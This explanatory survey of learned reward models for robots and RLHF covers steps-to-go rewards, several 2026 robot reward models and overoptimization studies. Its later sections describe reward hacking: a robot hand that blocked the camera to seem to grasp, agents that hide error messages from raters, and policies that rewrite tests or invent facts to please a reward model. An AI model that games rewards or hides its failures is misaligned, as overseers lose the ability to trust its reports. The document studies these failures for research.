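The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining term, −(1 − γ)d(o′,g), is a penalty at every step. With γ at 0.9, it equals one tenth of the time the demonstrators would still have needed. The robot does best by moving quickly into situations from which the demonstrators would soon have finished. The algebra is the same as for the homeostatic reward, with steps-to-go in place of the drive. Ending an episode early doesn't avoid the penalty, because the return is the same as if d had stayed at its last value forever.

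A robot can outperform its demonstrators this way. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to travel to a target. In the demonstrations, the point visited five other places first. A policy that imitated the demonstrations made the same detours, but after practice with the steps-to-go reward, it moved almost straight to the target.

The reward can also discourage a good shortcut. Suppose a cleaning robot is ten steps from its dock by the usual route but could get there in five by driving under the sofa. The people who demonstrated the task tended to get stuck under the sofa, and needed 40 more steps on average to reach the dock from there. On the usual route, the robot earns 1 per step, for a return of 6.5 with a discount factor of 0.9. On the shortcut, it loses 30 when it enters, because d, the estimated number of steps left, rises from 10 to 40. It earns nothing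 while d stays at 40, then earns 40 when it reaches the dock on the fifth step. The return is −3.8, so the robot learns to take the longer route.

Ghasemipour and colleagues consider this useful because it keeps the policy close to situations the demonstrators handled well. But the derivation assumes that d is accurate. They acknowledge that d is hard to learn for failures that don't appear in the demonstrations, especially if no recording shows a recovery. Their Aloha recordings contained only successful runs, although these were long enough to include recoveries from some mistakes.

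### What the robots learned by practicing

Most of the experiments used LanguageTable, in which a robot arm pushes blocks around a table in response to instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". On real robots, policies trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded about 62–63% of the time, whether they had learned from 20% or 80% of the available recordings. Practice raised this to about 87–88%, while adding only about 3% to the number of episodes for this kind of instruction. Each experiment took about 20 hours on three or four robots. One person watched all the robots and stepped in only when a block fell off the table or the blocks hadn't been shuffled for a few minutes.

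Practice raised success much more efficiently than additional demonstrations did. In simulation, spending 10% more robot time on practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

The reward also worked for an object that was not in the model's robot training data. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which tends to spin when the robot pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of training on two robots, success rose from about 63% to 85%, and the robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. In another test, further training on a simulated table raised the success of a model trained on real tables from about 22% to 59%.

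Web training seems to be what makes this possible. The researchers compared three reward models in simulation, always starting from the same kind of policy:

- PaLI had learned from images and text together.
- Uni-PaLI combined a vision model and a language model that had learned separately.
- The untrained version had the same architecture but started from random numbers.

All three then learned steps-to-go from the same robot recordings. PaLI's rewards led to the best policies. The untrained version's rewards led to the worst, which improved little when there were few recordings. PaLI with 20% of the recordings beat Uni-PaLI with 80%. Since only the reward model differed, web training must have improved the reward, not just the robot's control of its arm.

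In the simulated peg task, the peg has to reach the far end of the socket, which none of the cameras could show, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small bonus when the simulator reported that the peg was fully in. With this bonus, 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes produced a better policy than 10,000 demonstrations alone, and one about as good as 15,000 demonstrations did. This is evidence for a partly external reward. To get the same signal, a real robot would need something like a contact switch in the socket. The team built a physical version of the task, but the project ended before they could complete the practice stage.

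The gains also depend on when training stops. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that the success rate can fall after peaking if practice continues, and they call for better stopping rules to avoid overoptimizing the reward. They don't say how far it fell, and they leave the cause to future work. In the simulated LanguageTable experiments, they stopped when the success rate appeared to level off. A robot practicing alone could only monitor its own success detector, which relies on the same estimate d that the robot may have learned to exploit.

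### Reward models for many robots

Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a reward model for each robot setup. In 2026, several groups released reward models meant to work on robots and tasks they had not been trained on. Three of them, RoboReward, Robometer and Large Reward Models, all start from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, but they measure different things about what the robot did.

RoboReward takes a video of a whole attempt and a written instruction, and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) chose this scale after comparing several types of learned reward in simulation. Policies learned faster from progress scores than from success-or-failure scores, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

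The main difficulty was a shortage of failures, because most large collections of robot recordings show successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from these recordings by changing the instruction that went with a video, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the robot finished. Other language models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. With the addition of real attempts that people had graded, the training set had about 45,000 examples. Including the artificial failures in training reduced the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models from 1.45 to 0.85 points on the five-point scale.

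On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91. Lee and colleagues then used these rewards to train a real robot arm on two tasks it hadn't seen, and counted successes in 20 trials:

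| Reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgment | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the difference between RoboReward and human judgment could be due to chance, but RoboReward's advantage over Gemini on the monkey task is less likely to be.

A person would easily catch some of Gemini's errors. In one video, the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave a score of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave a 2. In a third, the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end, and the model again gave a 5. When Lee and colleagues asked for a description of each video, the model identified the objects correctly but got the decisive moment wrong. For the closed drawer, it described fingers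 closing around the handle and pulling. For the open one, its description stopped with the gripper ready to grasp. The model seems to have filled in how such a task usually goes. These scoring errors reward the robot for failing and give it too little reward for succeeding.

### Learning from failures without grading them

Robometer scores every frame, so a robot can receive a reward while it is still working. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it in *Robometer* on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as some of people. For a successful demonstration, the target score rises steadily with time, reaching 0.5 halfway through the video. This rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, and grading each frame by hand would be expensive. Robometer therefore learns from failures by comparing two videos and predicting which one better follows the instruction.

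Some comparisons paired a success with a failure at the same task. Others paired videos of two different tasks, and the video that didn't match the instruction also got a target score of 0 throughout. The rest paired a normal video with one that partly ran backward, to teach the model that progress can be lost. Robometer also learned to predict whether the robot had finished the task, and this prediction can be used to end an episode.

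Training on comparisons helped the model rank attempts by how successful they were, but it barely changed the result on a common test, which measures how closely the scores in a successful video rise with time. On recordings from new settings, the correlation on this common test was 0.93 for a version trained only on progress and 0.94 for the full model. When the researchers tested how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, the correlation was 0.31 for the first version and 0.64 for the full model. RoboReward's two versions had 0.50 and 0.47. A score that only counted the seconds would get a perfect result on the first test, but it would reward a cleaning robot for driving around a room that was already clean.

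On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. Each figure comes from 20 trials. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. *CriticHack* (2026) found that wrong-object failures can increase alongside successes during training, so a rising success rate doesn't rule out this problem.

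### Judging single frames

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models that need only one or two images, plus an optional image from the start of the episode. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one classifies the task as complete or incomplete, and one compares two images and picks the one closer to the goal. They took the training labels from the order of frames in recordings from 24 sources.

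As with the robot that faced the wall, the progress model's average error is a poor guide to what a policy will learn. Its average error on new images was 0.30, down from 0.38 before the extra training. If all eleven possible scores were equally common in the test, a model that always answered 0.5 would do better, with an average error of 0.27. But a constant answer would be useless as a reward, whereas the progress model ranked pairs of moments in simulated attempts correctly about 80% of the time.

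Wu and colleagues used each reward to train a simulated robot that already succeeded 55.6% of the time. Their progress model raised this to 58.9%, and the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. Robometer reached 57.4%, but RoboReward lowered success to 53.4%, perhaps because its designers trained it to score finished attempts. Adding the rewards from Wu and colleagues' three models gave 55.3%, worse than any one of them alone. The differences are small and each result comes from a single training run, so repeating the runs could easily change the order.

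On real robots, the progress scores determined which recordings the robot learned to imitate. The robot made 60 attempts at each of four tasks. The program repeated the best-scoring attempts in the training data, cut others off soon after their highest score, and threw out the worst. Success rates rose on all four tasks, including from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of a box. Using scores from Qwen3-VL without the extra training raised success on the tissue task even further, to 95%, but lowered success at opening a drawer from 47% to 18%. An off-the-shelf model's scores can therefore improve training on one task and harm it on another, and the robot has no way to tell which from the scores alone.

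### When the task goes backward

In each of these papers, the researchers' own model did best. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models and ways of using them on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, so the failures were genuine. People had marked when each part of a task was completed and when it was undone.

The final scores were fairly useful. The tenth of attempts that RoboReward or Robometer scored highest included about twice as many complete successes as a random selection of the same size. The step-by-step scores were much less reliable when the robot lost progress, such as by dropping a peg. Robometer's score fell in only 26% of these cases, and the smaller RoboReward model's score fell in 4%. RoboReward's score has only five levels, so it often didn't change at all.

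RynnValue, which estimates the seconds left until completion, is the closest of these models to the steps-to-go method. Its smaller version detected 51% of the setbacks, but only 15% of the setbacks it reported were real. The published figures imply that about a tenth of all changes were setbacks, so random reports would be right about 10% of the time. Newer general-purpose models did better but were still unreliable. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of frames, it detected 36% of the setbacks, and 33% of its reports were correct.

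The training data help explain this. In a successful demonstration, later frames are nearly always closer to the goal, so a model can learn to follow time or movement instead of the state of the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that running a video backward is only a partial remedy, because a real object doesn't fall in reverse. Putting an object in the wrong place is especially hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also found that paraphrasing the instruction led to contradictory rewards for the same attempt.

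Nearly every model did worse when the camera's view didn't include the decisive part of the scene, and none could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. When a view showed nothing of the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still gave scores that indicated progress. Extra cameras helped models with a separate input for each view. These models did better with three cameras, even when the main view was poor, than with one good view.

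Many of the recordings used to train these models came from a camera beside the robot. At a fixed workstation, we can count that camera as one of the robot's own sensors. A household robot would leave it behind when moving to another room, and would then have to score itself using onboard cameras, whose view its arm or body might block.

### Rewarding the policy's own confidence

A robot can also compute a reward without judging the scene at all. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, reward a policy for being confident about what to do next. If the robot can choose among n actions and the policy gives action i a probability of π(i), the reward is

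R = −(1/n) Σᵢ log(n · π(i))

This reward is zero when all actions are equally likely, and it grows as the policy concentrates on a few of them. With two actions, the reward is 0.51 for probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 1.61 for 99% and 1%. The idea comes from language models, whose answers are more often correct when the model is confident. Yong and colleagues suggest that a robot policy trained on many demonstrations will also be more confident when a task is going well.

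However, the formula does not take the task into account, so a cleaning robot gets the same reward for being 99% certain about driving into a table leg as for being 99% certain about driving toward the dirt. Yong and colleagues therefore combine confidence with a reward for true task success, to keep the policy from becoming overconfident in its mistakes. They weight success at 10 and confidence at 0.1. When they gave confidence too much weight, the policy forgot what it had learned and its performance collapsed.

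The ratio of 100 to 1 overstates the difference between the two rewards, because the robot earns the confidence reward at every step and the success reward only once. Without discounting, a policy with probabilities of 99% and 1% in the two-action example would earn as much confidence reward over 62 steps as it would earn from one success. The right balance therefore depends on the task length and the discount factor as well as the two weights.

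In a simulated house, adding the confidence reward to the success reward raised the success rate from 65% to 69% for fetching objects, and from 80% to 90% for finding objects by their use, such as something to sit on. Training also reached its best policy sooner, after 30 million steps instead of 50 million in one comparison.

The full method also uses a vision-language model to estimate progress, but only for the first 200,000 steps, because querying it at every step is slow and expensive. During this stage, the progress reward trains the robot's value estimates. The policy trains later, on confidence and success. The robot receives the progress reward only when the estimate reaches a new high. If the estimates were 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the mistaken 0.9 would use up nearly all the reward available for the rest of the episode. Yong and colleagues remove such spikes by comparing each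 estimate with those before and after it. Unlike the steps-to-go reward, the progress reward never falls below zero, so the robot receives no direct penalty for dropping an object.

Both the improvement and the safeguard depend on the simulator's success signal, which is always correct. In a real house, the large weight would have to go on a success detector's output instead, and a confident policy would also earn the full reward when the detector registered a false positive.

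## How internal rewards compare with reward models in RLHF

Developers of language models have a problem much like the cleaning robot's, because no sensor measures whether an answer is helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people to judge samples of a model's answers, train a network to predict the judgments, and use the network's predictions as the reward.

### From human choices to a reward

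*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on human-written answers to get a starting policy π₀. Next, the policy generates two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and developers train a reward model r on many such choices. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

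The second stage relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities of winning a comparison. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂,

P(person prefers y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])

Suppose the reward model gives the two answers scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the choice the person made. This loss is 0.20 if she picked the first answer and 1.70 if she picked the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more. If ten people compared these answers and eight preferred the first, the best-fitting difference would be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

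A reward model's scores have no natural zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that training on comparisons constrains only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all of them would change no prediction. This doesn't affect a chatbot, which gets one score per answer, but it would affect a robot that earns a reward for every attempt. Even a small reward for failure can favor many hopeless attempts over a few careful ones, as with the success detector. Comparisons between single attempts could not show whether a failure should earn that small reward or nothing.

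In the third stage, the policy π maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 50 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39 points. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The penalty is used because the reward model learned from answers that the starting policy wrote, so its scores are less trustworthy for answers that policy would rarely have written. Miao and colleagues object that the penalty also restricts the search for better answers.

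### The two rewards point by point

| | Cleaning robot's internal reward | Reward model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | A designer's formula, recordings of successful runs, or an owner's occasional marks | People's choices between pairs of answers |
| Information the reward function receives | Images and sensor readings from part of the house | Usually the whole prompt and answer, but not the facts they refer to |
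| Effect of the policy's actions on that information | They change the house, the viewpoint and sometimes the sensor | They produce the text, which is itself the thing to be judged |
| Frozen or refreshed | Usually frozen while the robot practices alone | Frozen within a round of training, often retrained between rounds |
| Checking the truth | Often easy, but only later, for example by weighing the dust bag | Easy for arithmetic, hard for advice or a long report |
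| Who notices an error | The owner, when she finds the dirt | Raters, if they can recognize the error, or users after release |

Steps-to-go labels and human preference labels introduce different errors. The steps-to-go labels in the previous section were exact because they counted time steps, but a model trained on them could learn to track elapsed time instead of progress. In RLHF, a person judges which of two answers is better, and that judgment may depend on tone or confidence as well as substance. Collecting more labels of the same kind averages out random errors but not these systematic ones.

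The third row of the table matters most. A camera image is only evidence about the rug, so the robot can change the image without changing the rug. In RLHF, the reward model receives the answer it has to score, so a chatbot can write a misleading answer but can't hide part of it from the reward model. This advantage shrinks when the quality of an answer depends on something outside the text, such as whether a citation exists, or when a language model runs commands on a computer and the rater reads only a log.

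### The hand that seemed to grasp

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the two kinds of reward together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which applied RLHF to simulated robots and video games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one with the better behavior. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the sum of the model's predicted rewards over each clip. The policy learned from the reward model at the same time, and people kept judging clips of its latest behavior. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. In the example above, this would lower the prediction from 82% to 79%.

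With 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated control tasks as agents that learned from the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. When the developers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, the resulting backflip was less elegant.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of this work, describes the robot hand. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people judging the clips couldn't tell the difference in a flat image, so they preferred clips that looked like a grasp. The reward model learned to predict that preference, and the policy learned to obtain the reward.

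This failure may have come from the people's view of the scene rather than from the robot's sensors. In the paper's simulated control tasks, people watched video while the reward model received the robot's own observations and actions. If the hand had the same arrangement, the reward model could have had enough information to distinguish a grasp from a near miss, but learned from people's choices to ignore the difference. To fix the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A robot that scored its own grasps could use a touch sensor in its fingers, which wouldn't depend on the camera angle.

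*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups camera-angle tricks with rewriting software tests. In both cases, the policy changes the channel through which someone oversees it.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

The people judging the hand could not tell how far it was from the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes the general case, where raters see only part of what the policy did. In the paper's model, a rater's belief assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened, given what she saw. She chooses between two runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but compares the returns she expects instead of the true ones.

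Let G be the true return of a run and G_obs the return the rater expects after seeing her part of it. If the same run always looks the same to her, ordinary RLHF with unlimited data learns G_obs, apart from a constant. The policy therefore maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average of G. Lang and colleagues define an overestimate and an underestimate for each run:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

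They then define two failures, comparing the policy with the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimate and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimate and a lower J.

Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner is away and judges its work from the photographs it sends:

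| Behavior | Grams removed (G) | Grams the owner expects (G_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the kitchen, leaving 5 of 20 grams in view | 15 | 15 |
| Sweep all 20 grams under the refrigerator | 0 | 18 |
| Clean the whole bedroom and send no photograph | 20 | 8 |
| Clean part of the bedroom and photograph it | 14 | 14 |

When the owner sees a spotless kitchen floor, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the 20 grams are in the bag, so she expects 18 grams. She is too trusting, and RLHF therefore favors sweeping over vacuuming, a failure called deceptive inflation. If she put the chance below 75%, RLHF would favor vacuuming. When she gets no photograph of the bedroom, she thinks there is only a 40% chance that the robot cleaned it. Because she trusts the robot too little in this case, RLHF favors taking photographs at the expense of cleaning, which is called overjustification.

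Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF's best policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not best by J_obs, then RLHF's policy must show at least one of the two failures. Since G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻ for every run, J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. RLHF's policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for RLHF's policy. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both.

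In the paper's examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can hide error messages, or it can print a long report that the rater would rather not read. In small simulations, the agent began to hide errors at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted. The predictions for the long report were right in all but four of the tested settings.

Knowing what raters believe helps somewhat. Lang and colleagues fitted a reward model that took the simulated rater's beliefs into account. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of four cases, while the adjusted version found it in three, one of them by luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. Feedback on that log reveals only an average of the rewards for the two behaviors, so no amount of feedback can separate those rewards. Real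 raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated rater's. Lang and colleagues suggest combining partial views, which are easy to collect, with some full views, which take more effort. For the robot's owner, this would mean occasionally coming home to watch the robot.

Evidence from larger models points the same way. Lang and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 in which deceptive behavior emerged after RLHF with raters who had partial information or limited time. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against two reward models that receive an answer but can't check its facts. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and they were equally accurate (79.8%) on new comparisons. The researchers asked the language models about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Before reinforcement learning,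 the models invented details in 83% to 95% of cases. Training against the Qwen-based reward model raised this to 97% to 100%. Training against the Llama-based one reduced it to 17% to 30%, but those models also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The labels came from larger reward models, so the study doesn't directly test the theory about human raters, but it does show that training against equally accurate reward models can produce opposite faults.

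### What repeated rounds of feedback do

In the 2017 experiments, people continued to judge the agent's new behavior as its policy changed. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Developers of language models now often repeat the whole cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the policy. They do this because, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) explains, a reward model trained on fixed data becomes unreliable once the policy's answers no longer resemble those data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists the Claude and Llama models among the systems for which repeating the cycle has worked.

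Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimization over four rounds. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true scores. In most tests, the reward models trained on its preference labels were about 100 times smaller. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point ended up with negative true scores. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from π₀ each time had positive true scores at the same distance. The gap between the learned and true scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained with every design.

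Two design choices mattered a great deal. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the policy from π₀ in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had overoptimized. A new reward model removes the incentive for a bad behavior, but the policy still has to unlearn it. In one configuration, the average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

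Old comparisons stayed correct here because the simulated judge never changed. But the cleaning robot with a cloudy lens would do better to weight recent marks more heavily.

Retraining a reward model can also fail to correct its errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that a policy affects its future reward model because the policy's answers become the next training data, an effect that ordinary training ignores. When the policy exploits an error in the reward model, the resulting answers dominate the data, and the retrained reward model can have the same error or a worse one. In their small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective.

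The cleaning robot shows why a reward model's capacity matters. Suppose the model's only input is how clean the floor looks. While the robot mostly vacuums, the owner gives clean-looking floors high marks, and the robot learns that it can get the same reward with less work by sweeping crumbs under the refrigerator. Once it mostly sweeps, the owner gives low marks, and the reward model learns to score clean-looking floors low, so vacuuming loses its reward too. More marks can't fix this, but a second input, such as the particle count, could let the model distinguish vacuuming from sweeping.

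Gauthier and colleagues propose correcting the reward for the policy's influence. In the simplest form of their method, the program adds a multiple of the latest change in the reward model's score:

corrected score = rₜ + γ(rₜ − rₜ₋₁)

Here t counts rounds of retraining, and γ is the strength of the correction, not a discount factor. If retraining lowered an answer's score from 8 to 6, the old score was probably too high and the new one may be too, so with γ at 1 the corrected score would be 4. In a test of a version for pairwise comparisons on a language model with a billion parameters, a judge preferred the corrected model's answers to those from standard repeated RLHF 55% of the time, excluding ties. The figure was 63% when the correction could use the true preferences, which a developer wouldn't have. These results show that the correction helps, but they don't show that standard RLHF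 got worse from round to round.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look because the setups differed. Wolf and colleagues kept all the data and got their best results when they reset the policy. In their main simulation, Gauthier and colleagues kept only the latest 50 examples and did not reset the policy. A household robot would probably be closer to the second case, since it has little reason to throw away what it has learned each week.

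### Language models that reward their own agreement

Repeated rounds need fresh labels, and people can supply only a limited number. Several groups have therefore tried to do without labels by rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, so the reward is informative at first.

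Suppose a model answers six of ten problems correctly 60% of the time and the other four correctly 40% of the time, and that each problem has only one wrong answer it ever gives. Its accuracy is 52%. With enough attempts, a majority vote will pick the correct answer to the first six problems and the wrong answer to the other four. If training rewards the majority answer until the model always gives it, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there, because the model now always gets the other four problems wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

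In practice, accuracy can rise much further at first and then collapse. The accuracy of Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked at about double its level before training. With two of their three training sets, it matched a model that learned from the correct answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts ended in 0.

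Other studies also found that agreement and accuracy can diverge. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster under voting than under training with correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared methods that reward agreement with methods that reward confidence. One of the confidence rewards uses the same formula Yong and colleagues gave to robots, averaged over the words of an answer. Performance rose and then fell with every method. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness, not on engineering choices. But training on small sets of problems avoided this decline, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

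Some remedies delay or prevent the reversal. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, which requires a small set of problems with known answers and so reintroduces some outside information. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also compares answers to rephrased versions of each question, and its votes stayed accurate in tests where the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cautions that safeguards for voting leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. Rephrasing a question, for example, can't catch errors the model makes on both versions. Success was more lasting when He and colleagues had a model check its answers to problems whose solutions are easier to verify than to find.

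The robots that practiced with a steps-to-go reward were better protected than a model rewarded by a vote among its own answers. Their reward model was frozen, so practice could not change it. Each reward also depended on a new camera image, and the blocks on the table partly determined what that image showed, whereas a vote among a model's own answers includes no new observation of the world.

### How far the analogy goes

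The analogy holds best for what happens to a fitted reward when a policy optimizes it. Wang and colleagues, in their study of the Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models, measured how much of the gain in reward had no true improvement behind it:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in true score) / (gain in reward)

The gains in reward and true score are both measured in units of the scores' usual spread. If the reward rises by 2 and the true score by 1.2, then 40% of the reward gain is not matched by the true score. After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model. The true score leveled off but hardly fell, so optimization here mostly wasted effort without undoing earlier progress.

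The same thing happens without human judgments or a learned reward. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) studied policies that practice in a learned simulator, where the reward is known and only the physics is estimated. They point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. The robot facing the wall has the same problem, except that its error is in the reward rather than the physics.

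The analogy weakens because a robot's actions affect what it observes later. In standard RLHF, prompts come from a fixed set. The policy can exploit the reward model's errors on the prompts it gets, but it can't choose prompts where the reward model is less accurate. A robot can drive to a room where its reward is wrong and stay there. It can also collect the same mistaken reward at every step, whereas a chatbot collects it once per answer. Language models that work as agents for hours at a time are closer to the robot in both respects.

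Physical outcomes have the advantage that someone can often measure them later. The owner can weigh the dust bag or move the refrigerator, but has no comparable way to measure whether last month's advice was good. The measurement improves the robot's behavior only if it affects the reward, and Wang and colleagues' experiments with audits suggest a way to do this. They replaced the reward for a random share of answers with the true score, minus a penalty if the original reward had been much too high. With the average penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers with mild penalties worked better than auditing 2% with severe ones, and a judge preferred the resulting answers about 4 percentage points more often. When the audits instead followed a fixed rule, there were early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold. Nobody appears to have repeated this with robots, but the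 results suggest that an owner should weigh the bag often and on unpredictable days.

Some failures of RLHF have no clear counterpart in a robot that scores itself. The best known is a preference for long answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' pairings, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens (words or parts of words), and across the four pairings length accounted for an estimated 14% to 30% of the unbacked gain. Formatting, such as bulleted lists, accounted for 35% in one pairing but at most 4% under the Llama-based reward model. These features raise the score because a judge may take them as signs of care. A longer route doesn't raise the reward from a dust sensor, and it lowers a steps-to-go reward. A robot whose score rises with time might also dawdle, but because of its training recordings rather than a judge's taste. Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear,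 also requires a judge with opinions. Excessive caution, which Miao and colleagues also list, does have a rough counterpart in the robot that parks at the wall. The other failures could easily appear in the household robot too if it wrote a daily account of its work and the owner graded the account instead of the floor.

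## What optimization does to errors in the reward

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with language models, the true score leveled off while the reward kept rising. Earlier experiments found that the true score can also fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges, whose labels would have cost too much, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs of answers that the large model had labeled. When they optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

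They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a sets the size of the early gains, and b sets how quickly errors overtake them. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching this peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held in a later test with up to 60,000.

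If the errors were independent of the true score and both followed a bell curve, selecting for a high reward would favor some answers because of their errors, but the true score would still rise. If both had equal spreads, half of each gain in reward would be a gain in the true score. Since the true score fell, the errors must either have some other distribution or depend on the kind of answer the policy moves toward.

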